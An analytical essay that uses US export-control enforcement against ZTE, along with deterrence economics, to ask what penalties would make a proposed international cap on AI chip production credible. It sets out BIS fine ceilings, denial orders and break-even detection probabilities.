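# Export-control penalties against ZTE, Seagate and TSMC as a guide to sanctions for breaking a chip-production quota

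## How US export controls punish chip firms, and what a chip-production quota is

A chip-production quota is a limit, set by international agreement, on how many AI chips a firm or country may make in a given period. No such agreement is in force. The case for a quota is that developers train and run large AI models on very large numbers of accelerators, which are processors built for those calculations, so limiting the supply would limit how fast anyone could expand AI computing. Few factories can make the most advanced accelerators, and each factory costs billions of dollars, so inspectors would find the factories easier to watch than software or researchers.

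Anyone drafting a quota would have to decide what to count, because one accelerator may contain several dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. The dies are usually made by a foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC that manufactures chips designed by others, and a different firm may package and sell the finished product. A foundry could break the quota by processing more wafers than it is allowed and leaving the extra ones out of its reports. A designer could break it without the foundry's knowledge by ordering accelerator dies through a front company that describes them as something else. Governments could also cheat by hiding a plant or ignoring a favored domestic company's overproduction, and fining a company does little to prevent that.

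A foundry tempted to exceed a chip-production quota will weigh the profit on the extra chips against the punishment it expects, so the quota's designers need to know which penalties on chipmakers are credible. A treaty can set a fine of any size, but it is harder to know in advance whether a government would impose it on a firm that much of its own industry depends on. The best guide is how governments have treated such firms before, and the closest cases are those of technology companies that broke US export controls. The comparison is only partial, because export controls restrict who may receive a chip, while a quota would restrict how many chips anyone makes.

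### Why a factory in Taiwan falls under US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces controls on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which since August 2018 have rested on a permanent statute, the Export Control Reform Act. *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022), an appeals court opinion on a challenge by the courier company FedEx, traces peacetime controls back to 1949 and notes that the older statutes were temporary. Whenever one lapsed, the President kept the regulations in force by orders under a separate emergency-powers law. The 2017 fine on the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE predates the 2018 act.

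The regulations include the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense and other departments decides who goes on it. The committee does not have to prove that a company broke the law. For Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, it found "reasonable cause to believe" that the company had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests (BIS, 2023). Huawei and a number of its foreign affiliates went on the list on 16 May 2019. From that day, anyone shipping them an item subject to the regulations needed a licence, even if the item was moving between two foreign countries.

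That left a large gap, because a chip made in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in China may never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule fills much of that gap by extending US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology. The version that BIS applies to Huawei covers an item only if it meets both a product test and a customer test.

A foreign-made item meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is the direct product of such technology. The second route matters most for a foundry. Even if nothing in a chip's design comes from the United States, the wafers meet the test, finished or not, if an essential machine on the production line derives from the specified US technology. The factory's location makes no difference, so the same reasoning applies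 in Singapore.

The customer test is met if there is knowledge that Huawei, or another company with the same mark on the Entity List, is a party to the transaction, for example as the buyer, end user or an intermediate recipient. It is also met if there is knowledge that the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders.

BIS arrived at this version in two steps. The law firm Paul Hastings' *Commerce Simplifies—But Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei* explains that an interim version covered only items based on Huawei's own input, such as chips made to its designs, so a foreign manufacturer could still sell Huawei an off-the-shelf chip. The version that took effect on 17 August 2020 dropped that condition and covered standard products as well as custom ones. In February 2022, BIS moved the rule into a single section with its other foreign direct product rules, where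 it remains.

One of those other rules covers accelerators, whoever the customer is. A foreign-made chip in the controlled advanced-computing categories is subject to US regulations wherever it is going, if it is made with the specified US technology or equipment. Whether the seller needs a licence depends mainly on the destination and the customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations, with an exclusion for qualifying customers that have US headquarters. BIS also presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled accelerator if it has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, and the new rule gives foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

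Subsidiaries are a weak point in these controls. In September 2025 BIS published a rule that would treat a foreign company as listed if listed companies owned at least half of it. BIS suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, the restrictions do not automatically cover a subsidiary that BIS has not named, but a seller who knows the goods will go to the listed parent still needs a licence.

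### The administrative fine and its ceiling

BIS can fine a company without going to a criminal court. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for the 2018 Act sets the maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction behind it, whichever is greater. Commerce adjusts the fixed sum for inflation, and it has been $374,474 since 15 January 2025. The White House budget director cancelled the 2026 adjustment because the government shutdown of late 2025 prevented statisticians from producing the October price data that the formula requires (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The continuously updated online federal regulations still listed the 2025 figure in August 2026 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*).

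For any sale of commercial size, the fixed sum hardly matters, and the penalty depends mainly on the transaction value. BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, the part of the regulations on procedure and settlements, defines transaction value as the dollar value of the sale shown in invoices, bills of lading or customs filings. If those documents do not establish the value, BIS may consider the market value of the goods or what the seller gained.

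Suppose a foundry sells $50 million of dies to a listed company without a licence. The table gives the maximum fine for that sale and some variants, assuming each shipment is charged as one violation. The penalty ratio is the fine divided by the transaction value.

| Invented sale | Twice the value of each shipment | Ceiling on the total fine | Penalty ratio at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shipment worth $100,000 | $200,000 | $374,474 | 3.7 |
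| One shipment worth $50 million | $100 million | $100 million | 2 |
| Ten shipments worth $5 million each | $10 million | $100 million | 2 |
| 1,000 shipments worth $50,000 each | $100,000 | about $374 million | 7.5 |

The fixed sum equals twice the value of the sale when the sale is worth $187,237. Above that value, the maximum penalty is twice the sale, so a seller can't reduce it by splitting a large order. Splitting the order into pieces worth less than that raises the total maximum, because the fixed sum then applies to each piece.

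The maximum fine is also based on the foundry's own invoice. If the buyer turns those $50 million of dies into accelerators worth $500 million, BIS can still fine the foundry at most $100 million on that one charge.

A penalty ratio of 2 is a limit per violation, and a single export can involve several violations, such as shipping without a licence and filing false export papers. In cases that settle early, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction. It reserves the right to bring every available charge if talks fail, so a firm that refuses to settle may face a higher maximum penalty for the same conduct.

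BIS's Office of Export Enforcement first investigates, then may close the matter, send a warning letter or issue a formal charging letter. A company that contests the charges can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the head of BIS for a final order. Many cases settle first, often for less than the maximum penalty if, for instance, the firm reported itself. Peters, a BIS enforcement official, has argued that even that maximum is too low, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

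### Denial orders, suspended penalties and audits

For a company that depends on American equipment, a denial order may be a greater threat than a fine. BIS can issue one to bar a firm from taking part in trade in goods subject to US export controls. Under the standard terms in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the firm may not buy, receive, use, sell or finance such goods when they come from the United States, or benefit from such a deal in any other way. Nobody else may supply the firm with any item subject to the regulations or service US-origin equipment that it already owns. A chipmaker under a standard order would therefore lose spare parts and maintenance for its American machines, as well as access to new ones. BIS can also write a narrower order, limited to particular goods, destinations or customers.

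A temporary denial order has the same effect, but its purpose is to prevent an imminent violation. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue one without first hearing from the company. It lasts up to 180 days. BIS can renew it, and each renewal can last up to a year if BIS sees a pattern of repeated violations.

BIS can suspend a fine or a denial order for a probation period. If the firm breaks the terms of its settlement during that period, BIS can revoke the suspension and collect the full fine or put the denial order into effect. One reason to suspend a fine is that the firm cannot afford the amount its conduct would otherwise warrant. In less serious cases, BIS may impose no fine and instead use a suspended denial order with conditions such as staff training.

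Those conditions often include audits of the company's export compliance, done either by the company itself or by a qualified outsider it pays. Seagate's 2023 settlement combined a $300 million fine with several years of audits and a five-year suspended denial order. A more intrusive condition is a monitor, an outsider who follows the firm's compliance for several years and reports on it to a court after a criminal case or to BIS under a settlement. ZTE had to accept this kind of supervision.

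### Criminal penalties

BIS can refer a case to the Justice Department for prosecution, but only a federal court can convict and sentence. The maximum penalty under the 2018 Act is a $1 million fine for each violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The fine limit stays the same however large the sale, so it is trivial for a large chipmaker. Forfeiture grows with the sale, because a convicted company must give up property traceable to the violation's gross proceeds, which means revenue with no deduction for the cost of making the goods. After a conviction, BIS can also deny export privileges for up to ten years. Criminal and administrative cases over the same conduct can proceed at the same time.

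### Liability without intent

Criminal punishment requires that the defendant acted willfully, but BIS can generally impose an administrative fine under strict liability, which means it has to prove that the violation happened but not that the company intended it.

BIS charged FedEx with 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to recipients in France and Pakistan that were on the Entity List. BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software did not flag a shipment unless the recipient's name exactly matched the listed name, even if the address was the same or nearly the same. FedEx settled for $500,000 and outside audits, then sued, arguing that nobody can aid and abet a violation without knowing about it. FedEx lost. Judge Millett held that the statute's wording, earlier rulings and the deference courts owe the executive on national security all supported Commerce's reading. Commerce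 had held the same view for decades. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, an earlier case over generators shipped to the Iranian airline, the official in charge insisted that civil penalties require no proof of knowledge.

The FedEx ruling is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because Congress has exempted Commerce's work under the 2018 Act from ordinary court review. FedEx could win only by showing that the department had plainly overstepped its powers, a standard few challengers could meet. A chip firm that thinks BIS has misread the law is therefore unlikely to win in court, which strengthens the agency's position in settlement talks.

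Some charges do require knowledge, such as selling, financing or servicing an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. But BIS defines knowledge broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, which BIS infers from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. A sales manager who suspects that a customer is a front for Huawei and deliberately avoids asking may well know it in the legal sense.

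This definition matters more to a foundry than strict liability does, because the customer test in the Huawei rule depends on what the foundry knows. If a front company deceives a foundry completely, and nothing about the order should have made the foundry suspicious, that rule does not cover the dies. The foundry has then not violated it, so strict liability under the rule does not arise. Once the warning signs add up to a high probability that Huawei is involved, the dies are controlled and the foundry is liable whether or not it intended to supply Huawei. A dispute over such a sale is therefore likely to centre on what the foundry could see in the order and the design files, and on what it asked its customer.

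## How large a penalty has to be to deter

The statutory maximum caps the fine a chipmaker can face, but a firm considering an unlawful sale also weighs how likely the fine is and how much the sale would earn. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) set out the standard economic model of this choice, in which a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring in another activity. Raising either the probability of conviction or the size of the punishment therefore reduces the number of offences. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives the simplest form of the model, for a risk-neutral offender, who considers only the average outcome.

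### The break-even probability

Let G be the firm's gain from a violation, F the fine, and p the probability that the firm ends up paying it. The expected fine is p times F, and it deters the firm when

pF ≥ G.

The break-even probability is the chance of punishment at which the expected penalty equals the gain. It is G/F, where G is the gain and F is the fine. If a sale earns $25 million and the fine is $100 million, the break-even probability is 25%, and the violation is profitable on average only if the chance of punishment is lower than that.

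G is the extra profit from breaking the law, which may differ from the whole profit on the sale. A foundry with idle machines gains the full profit, but one that could have sold the same wafers to a lawful customer gains only the difference in profit between the two sales.

Some penalties take back the gain and add a fine. A punished firm then loses F + G, so the condition becomes p(F + G) ≥ G and the break-even probability falls to G/(F + G), or 20% in the example. Confiscation without a fine deters only if punishment is certain, because a firm that is caught just returns its profit and is no worse off than if it had complied.

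*Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage* (Stansbury, 2025) applied the same method to employers who underpay their staff. Those who are caught often pay little more than the money they saved. A typical US firm would have a financial reason to comply only if it expected a 47% to 83% chance of detection by the Labor Department. MIT Sloan describes the calculation as dividing each dollar of unpaid wages by the total cost the violator should expect, so a figure of 83% means that a detected employer pays about $1.20 for every $1 it underpaid.

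Polinsky and Shavell mostly ask what fine would be best for society. Their answer is the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so that people go ahead only when their gain exceeds the harm. That makes sense for a factory whose products are worth some pollution. But export controls are meant to stop a prohibited sale however profitable it is, so the fine has to be measured against the seller's gain.

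### What a cap of twice the sale allows

For a large sale, the maximum administrative fine is twice the transaction value. If m is the profit margin and k is the penalty ratio, meaning the fine divided by the transaction value, the expected fine equals the profit when the probability of being fined is m/k. This break-even probability does not depend on the value of the sale.

| Penalty ratio | Profit margin | Break-even probability, fine only | Break-even probability, fine plus confiscated profit |
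|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 83% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 50% | None is high enough | 62.5% |

At the legal maximum, then, a one-in-four chance of punishment is enough to deter a firm with a 50% margin. But if the fine is only 0.3 times the value of the sale, a $50 million sale at that margin earns $25 million and leads to a $15 million fine, so the firm keeps $10 million even if BIS punishes it every time. Hiring more inspectors would not deter the firm. The government would have to raise the fine above the profit or confiscate the profit too.

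Delay also makes a fine cheaper. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100 million fine paid five years after the sale costs it the equivalent of about $62 million at the time of the sale. To offset a $25 million gain, the probability of being fined must then be 40% rather than 25%.

Settling for less than the full fine weakens deterrence by less than the size of the discount. Suppose a firm faces a $100 million fine, both sides put the government's chance of winning at 60%, and each would spend $5 million on the case. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the firm should accept any settlement up to $65 million and the government should accept anything above $55 million. A $60 million settlement is 40% below the full fine, but most of that discount reflects the chance that the government would have lost. Settling weakens deterrence only because the firm saves its legal costs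 and avoids the risk of a trial. The government could make up for that by raising the fine, unless it is already at the cap.

### Two chances in one number

The probability p is d times q, where d is the chance that the authorities discover the violation and q is the chance that, once they have discovered it, they impose the penalty it deserves and keep it in force.

If a firm must face a 25% chance of punishment to be deterred, and the government punishes half of the violations it discovers, it must discover half of all violations. If it punishes fewer than a quarter of those it discovers, even discovering every violation would not be enough.

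Discovery rates are hard to know because nobody can count the violations that stay hidden. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that only a third of frauds by large listed companies come to light. If the same were true of unlawful chip sales, the government would have to punish at least three-quarters of the cases it found to reach 25% of all violations. The rate for chip sales may differ, because false accounts and mislabelled shipments leave different evidence.

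Mistakes weaken the penalty further. Suppose the government clears 20% of the guilty firms it investigates and punishes 10% of the innocent ones. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, deterrence then falls to 70% of what it would be without errors. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence because a firm gains less from obeying the law if it may be fined anyway.

Governments often offer a discount to firms that report themselves, which saves the cost of detection. Polinsky and Shavell show that this barely weakens deterrence if the reduced fine is just below the expected fine. With a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $100, so a $99 fine for those who confess gives them a reason to come forward and lowers the expected penalty by only $1. Actual policy can be far more generous. In May 2025 the US Justice Department's criminal division promised not to charge companies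 that report themselves, cooperate fully and fix the problem. Admati and colleagues find that deep discounts can increase misconduct, because a firm can profit from it for a while and then report it on favourable terms.

### Trading bans and threats too costly to carry out

A chipmaker has to consider other losses besides a fine. Becker proposed converting every punishment into the sum of money that would hurt the offender equally. For a denial order, that sum, B, is roughly the profit the firm would lose while it could not get US-controlled equipment, parts and software. If the fine and the denial order always came together, the condition for deterrence would be p(F + B) ≥ G.

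In practice a government may be much readier to impose a fine than a ban, so it is better to give each its own chance of imposition:

d(q₁F + q₂B) ≥ G,

where q₁ is the chance of the fine after discovery and q₂ the chance of the ban. Take the sale that earned $25 million and led to a $15 million fine. Suppose the government discovers 30% of such sales and fines 90% of the firms it discovers, and a ban would cost the firm $2 billion. With a 2% chance of a ban after discovery, the expected penalty is about $16 million and the sale still pays. With a 5% chance it is about $34 million, and the firm should stay away. The balance tips at around 3.5%. For a firm this dependent on American technology, nearly all the deterrence comes from the ban, and it turns on a probability so low that an outsider could hardly measure it.

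The government may be less likely to impose the ban because it is so large. For example, a $100 million fine that follows discovery 80% of the time would have an expected loss after discovery of $80 million. A ban that costs the company $2 billion but follows only 3% of the time would have an expected loss of $60 million, so the fine would deter more. Because the ban costs 20 times as much as the fine, it would deter more only if the government were more than one-twentieth as likely to impose it, which here means more than 4% of the time.

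Such reluctance is likely. Becker observed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. Admati and colleagues write that, with large companies, officials worry about harm to employees, customers and others who did nothing wrong, and politicians protect firms they consider important. A ban on a major foundry would also deprive its American suppliers of a customer. The foundry's managers know this, so they will take the threat less seriously.

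A well-known argument for severe penalties is that a government can raise the fine, spend less on detection, and keep the expected penalty the same. In the basic model, the cheapest policy is therefore the largest possible fine with a low chance of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that many scholars consider this result unrealistic. The result holds only if the government can raise the penalty without becoming less willing to impose it. A very large penalty also gives offenders more reason to hide what they are doing.

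A severe penalty that does not rise with the offence also gives an offender little reason to stop at a small one. Polinsky and Shavell call this incentive marginal deterrence. In their example, a polluter whose expected fine is $100 for dumping one gallon and $500 for dumping five has a reason to stop at one. A fine proportional to sales gives a foundry the same kind of incentive. But once a foundry has sold enough to trigger a ban of fixed length, selling another thousand wafers does not lengthen the ban, though it may make discovery more likely. This is a case for reserving the ban for large or repeated violations and punishing the rest with fines that grow with the sale.

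### Managers and shareholders

The person who approves a sale rarely pays the company's fine. A sales director who receives 1% of the profit on a deal would earn a $250,000 bonus this year from the $25 million sale. If the fine arrives in five years, the shareholders will pay it, and the director may have left. But a director who fears losing a career or going to prison may turn down a sale that would be profitable for the shareholders even after the expected fine.

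Shareholders can influence that choice through pay. In a model by Admati and colleagues, a manager divides effort between an activity that benefits society and one that harms it, and the company designs a stock-based contract to maximise profit after fines. A higher fine reduces misconduct if the contract stays the same. But if misconduct is still profitable, the company can rewrite the contract and undo much or all of the effect. Admati and colleagues assume that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, so their result is of little use for predicting the effect of a fine above the break-even point. It suggests that raising a fine from far below that point to slightly below it may achieve very little.

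Fining managers may not solve the problem, because a company can give them more shares to make up for the risk or promise to cover their losses. Polinsky and Shavell add that a manager may be unable to pay a fine large enough to matter. They see a role for prison in such cases, since a firm's own sanctions, such as dismissal or a pay cut, may not control its employees. Prosecutors would have to charge individuals, and they often do not. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* describes how PG&E, a utility, pleaded guilty to causing deaths in a fire and paid the maximum penalty of $3.4 million, less than $42,000 for each death. Prosecutors charged no executives or employees.

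### What research on corporate fines finds

In the simplest model, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it, but attitudes to risk change this. Becker showed that for people who dislike risk, raising the punishment by a given percentage deters more than raising its probability by the same percentage. For people who like risk, the reverse is true. There is little evidence on which group companies resemble.

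The broadest review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found only weak evidence that punitive sanctions deter corporate offending. It pooled studies of laws, inspections and punishments, and only four of its 25 average effects were statistically significant. For punitive sanctions on companies, ten results from studies that compared firms at a single point in time gave an average correlation of 0.083 with lower offending. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so the true effect could be zero. Combinations of different measures had a slightly higher average of 0.114, from six results, which was statistically significant. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), which drew on 58 studies, also found a consistent deterrent effect only where authorities combined several kinds of measure.

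CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department evidence rating, labels these strategies "Ineffective" based on the 2014 review. That label is too strong because most of the studies could not separate the effect of punishment from other influences. Regulators may also punish most where offending is worst, which would hide a deterrent effect. But the weaker study designs tended to show more deterrence than the stronger ones, so better research would not necessarily show that fines deter.

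Shimshack and Ward (2005) found a much larger effect in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, which tracked 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996 using their monthly reports of two kinds of water pollution. The mills committed 423 violations, and regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Yet an additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, because other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did.

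Fines of that size can't have deterred the mills by their cost alone. Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation, and say each fine showed neighbouring mills that the regulator was willing to use its powers. In the terms used above, the mills raised their estimate of q. The maximum penalty may matter too, since Shimshack and Ward cite a study by Stafford in which hazardous-waste violations fell after the legal maximum rose. But a foundry may learn less from a rival's fine than a paper mill does, because only a few foundries make advanced chips and each case is unusual, whereas a state regulator deals with the same mills month after month.

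Earnhart and Friesen compared the effects of the size and certainty of punishment in two studies. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (2012), they put hypothetical scenarios to environmental managers at firms subject to US water-pollution law, who responded equally to larger fines and likelier ones. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2023), they used actual wastewater discharges from chemical plants. Where both the likelihood and the size of punishment were high, increasing either reduced pollution, and likelihood had the larger effect. Where both were low, increases were counterproductive. The simple model cannot explain this last result, which suggests that making weak enforcement slightly tougher may not improve compliance.

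The case for a few very large penalties comes from research on financial sanctions. In *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations*, Preble and Early studied penalties that the US Treasury's sanctions office imposed on 207 firms between 2010 and 2021. Among American firms, the most prominent paid on average 5.2 times as much as the least prominent, and among foreign firms the ratio was more than 18. Preble and Early argue that the office makes examples of well-known companies because executives remember those cases and are too frightened by them to give much thought to how rare they are. They add that a public penalty harms a firm's reputation as well as its finances. Their statistics explain the size of the penalties but do not measure whether other firms then complied. For evidence of compliance, they rely on earlier research, including their own.

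### Whether firms calculate at all

One objection is that companies do not calculate break-even probabilities when deciding whether to break the law. Employees make careless mistakes, managers follow habit, and nobody inside the firm knows the true chance of detection. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* notes that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chances of getting caught, though that finding comes from research on individual crime and may not apply to companies. Earnhart and Friesen's 2012 study found that corporate culture also affects compliance.

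Becker anticipated part of the objection. His approach assumes only that offences become less common as punishment becomes likelier or harsher, and does not require perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". Polinsky and Shavell replace the true probability and fine with the ones the offender believes in, and the condition keeps the same form. But a government then needs to know what firms believe, and those beliefs may be slow to change when enforcement does. The break-even probability is therefore a poor forecast of how often firms will offend, and is more useful as a test of the penalty. If the fine is smaller than the profit, a firm that does calculate has no financial reason to obey, and the government is relying on the firm's conscience, its concern for its reputation or its fear of something other than the fine.

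The size of the fine matters even to a firm that would never knowingly break the law, because the firm still has to decide how much to spend on preventing mistakes. Suppose that checking customers more carefully costs a foundry $3 million a year and cuts its annual chance of a $100 million fine from 5% to 1%. The checks are worth the money because they save $4 million a year in expected fines. If the fine were $50 million, they would save only $2 million, and a foundry that considered only money would not make them.

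## ZTE: the 2017 fine, the 2018 ban and its withdrawal

The US government has used both a very large fine and a full trading ban against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phone networks and handsets. In late summer 2011, four senior ZTE executives, including the chief executive, signed a report by the company's legal department on the risks of selling American equipment to countries under US embargo. The report listed large civil penalties, prison for senior managers and a place on a "Blacklist" that would stop ZTE buying US products, with examples of Chinese firms that had been put on it. The executives continued the sales and approved a plan to manage the risk. The plan assigned more than 70 employees from over 20 departments to committees, with an award of about $64,000 to encourage them.

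The 2011 report is part of the evidence in the charging letter attached to the Bureau of Industry and Security's March 2017 *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*. ZTE admitted all 380 violations alleged in the letter.

### American equipment for Iran and North Korea

ZTE signed contracts with two Iranian telephone companies in late 2010. One was to build and run a mobile network for Rightel, an operator set up by a state-owned fund. The other, which included a surveillance function, was to expand the network of the Telecommunications Company of Iran, whose majority owner was a consortium tied to the Revolutionary Guard. Both networks depended on American routers, servers and software that ZTE needed a US licence to send to Iran. According to the charging letter, the Iranian companies would not have made the deals without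 those items.

The American goods made up less than a tenth of the sales that depended on them, if the contract total below is roughly right. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* values the goods at about $32 million. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 7, 2017* (2017), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, counts 251 transactions worth $39.6 million. Rightel's first purchase order came to about $165 million, and the Telecommunications Company of Iran's contract had a stated value of $130 million. In 2014 a Chinese intermediary acting for ZTE signed two more contracts, worth $95 million and $94 million. The four sums add up to about $485 million, although the 2014 contracts may cover some of the same work as the earlier ones.

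On 283 occasions between February 2010 and June 2015, ZTE handed over equipment containing American parts to staff or agents of a North Korean state telecoms company. The handovers took place in China, and ZTE knew the buyers would drive the goods across the border. The charging letter gives no value for these shipments.

ZTE first tried to hide the Iranian trade behind Beijing 8 Star, a company that two ZTE employees had set up in 2009. Beijing 8 Star was supposed to buy and ship the American goods so that ZTE's name would not appear. But other firms refused to deal with it because it had no credit history or reputation, even within China, so ZTE bought and shipped most of the goods itself. Its staff packed American items between non-American ones, in case a customs officer opened a container, and left the American items off the customs declarations. They also referred to Iran as "YL" in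 internal documents.

### How investigators found out

Reuters exposed ZTE's Iranian sales in March 2012, and BIS then served a subpoena on the company's American subsidiary. ZTE slowed its shipments and suspended them in May. In the summer of 2013 a team that included ZTE's lawyers visited Iran to assess the projects, and the lawyers came back opposed to resuming shipments. Senior managers overruled them that November at a meeting chaired by the chief executive.

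This time ZTE chose an intermediary with a real trading history. The intermediary signed contracts with the Iranian customers and collected the goods from ZTE's warehouse. ZTE changed its code word for Iran to "Qatar" and removed only the names of Iranian customers from its sales system. The shipments continued until January 2016. Meanwhile, ZTE told its outside lawyers that the Iranian business had ended, and the lawyers repeated this to investigators.

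The lawyers had hired forensic accountants to check ZTE's records, so ZTE had to deceive the accountants as well. In early 2016 a team of 13 employees removed the later Iranian sales from the company's databases. An automatic system deleted the team's emails every night, and each member signed an agreement to pay ZTE about $150,000 if they revealed the work.

On 8 March 2016 BIS put ZTE on the Entity List, citing the 2011 report and a second internal document about using shell companies. On 24 March it issued a temporary licence that restored ZTE's access to American goods. On 6 April, 29 days after the listing, ZTE began to correct its false statements. The Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* attributes ZTE's willingness to negotiate to the supply cutoff. The timing supports that account, since four years of investigation had produced only a pause in the shipments.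 But BIS had also just shown that it had ZTE's own plans for evading the law, so fear of the evidence may have mattered as much as fear of losing suppliers.

### The $1.19 billion settlement

ZTE settled with three U.S. departments at once in March 2017. The penalties totaled $1.19 billion (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty*, 2017), but ZTE had to pay only $892 million of that.

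| Agency | Penalty | Payable | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (Commerce) | $661.0 million | $361.0 million | $300.0 million |
| Justice Department, criminal fine | $287.0 million | $287.0 million | none |
| Justice Department, forfeiture | $143.5 million | $143.5 million | none |
| OFAC (Treasury) | $100.9 million | $100.9 million | none |
| Total | $1,192.4 million | $892.4 million | $300.0 million |

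OFAC's share of the fine was 95% of the $106 million maximum it could have imposed. That maximum was about 2.7 times the value of the transactions. The average transaction was worth only about $158,000, so for many of them the fixed sum per violation probably exceeded twice their value.

The fixed limit at the time, $289,238 per violation, allowed a fine of at most $110 million for 380 violations. Most of BIS's $661 million share must therefore depend on the other limit, twice the transaction value. The most likely basis is the conspiracy charge, because it covers the Iranian contracts as a whole. If so, BIS included more than the price of the American parts in the transaction value.

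The penalty ratio depends heavily on that choice. The $892 million was about 28 times the Justice Department's figure for the American goods, but only 1.8 times the rough total for the contracts. The contracts are the better measure of ZTE's incentive, because the American parts made the whole sale possible. ZTE's gross margin was about 29% in 2014 and 2015, according to its *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement*. At that margin the contracts would have earned about $140 million before overheads, so the company paid more than six times its gain. The break-even probability is about 16%.

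The settlement also required a monitor to report on ZTE's compliance for three years and ZTE to submit six annual audits. BIS suspended a seven-year denial order, along with the $300 million, on condition that ZTE committed no further violations. Ross, the commerce secretary, said the suspended penalties would provide long-term deterrence.

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, doubted that the settlement would change ZTE's behaviour. It pointed out that ZTE had removed only a handful of the officials directly implicated and kept many other senior people who had probably known of the scheme. ZTE could also withhold documents that the Chinese government considered state secrets.

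### The letters about bonuses

ZTE had promised to punish the employees responsible. In a letter of 30 November 2016, while it was still negotiating, it described disciplinary measures it had taken or would soon take. In a second letter, on 20 July 2017, when the suspended ban was already in place, it confirmed that it had carried them out against nine named employees. Together the letters covered 39 employees and officials.

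In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its rights under the settlement to ask for the current job, pay and bonuses of each employee involved. ZTE sent the letters of reprimand about a month after the request, more than a year after it had first described them. It had also promised to cut some 2016 bonuses by 30% to 50%. According to BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, all but one of the employees concerned had received the bonus. ZTE's lawyers admitted the false statements by telephone on 6 March. A week later BIS gave notice that it might activate the suspended penalties.

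ZTE replied that it could not have meant to deceive anyone, because it had no reason to risk $300 million and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and reducing some bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait for an internal investigation. BIS answered that ZTE had been taking irrational risks for years, and that the statements were false whatever its motives.

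ZTE's question is still a good one, because the lie would have saved so little money. Suppose the promised cuts came to $5 million, a generous guess for 39 people. Shareholders' equity in ZTE was RMB 31.6 billion at the end of 2017, or about $4.7 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. If a ban would have wiped that out, a chance of about one in 900 that the lie would lead to one was enough to make the expected loss larger than the saving. Perhaps the managers believed that nobody would check, or that BIS would never impose the ban. Or nobody may have weighed the company's interests at all. The people deciding on discipline would have had to punish colleagues for carrying out a plan that the leadership had approved, while the shareholders would bear most of the loss if BIS found out.

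On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order in full, with an end date of 13 March 2025. It could have collected the $300 million instead, but it reasoned that this was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when $892 million had not. The immediate offence was lying about employee discipline, and BIS did not accuse ZTE of any new shipment to Iran or North Korea.

### The halt in operations

On 9 May, 24 days after the ban was ordered, ZTE told investors that its major operating activities had ceased, according to Chan (2018), in *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*. It had already asked the Commerce Department to suspend the ban. Meyer (2018), in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*, thought the ban might have put the company out of business.

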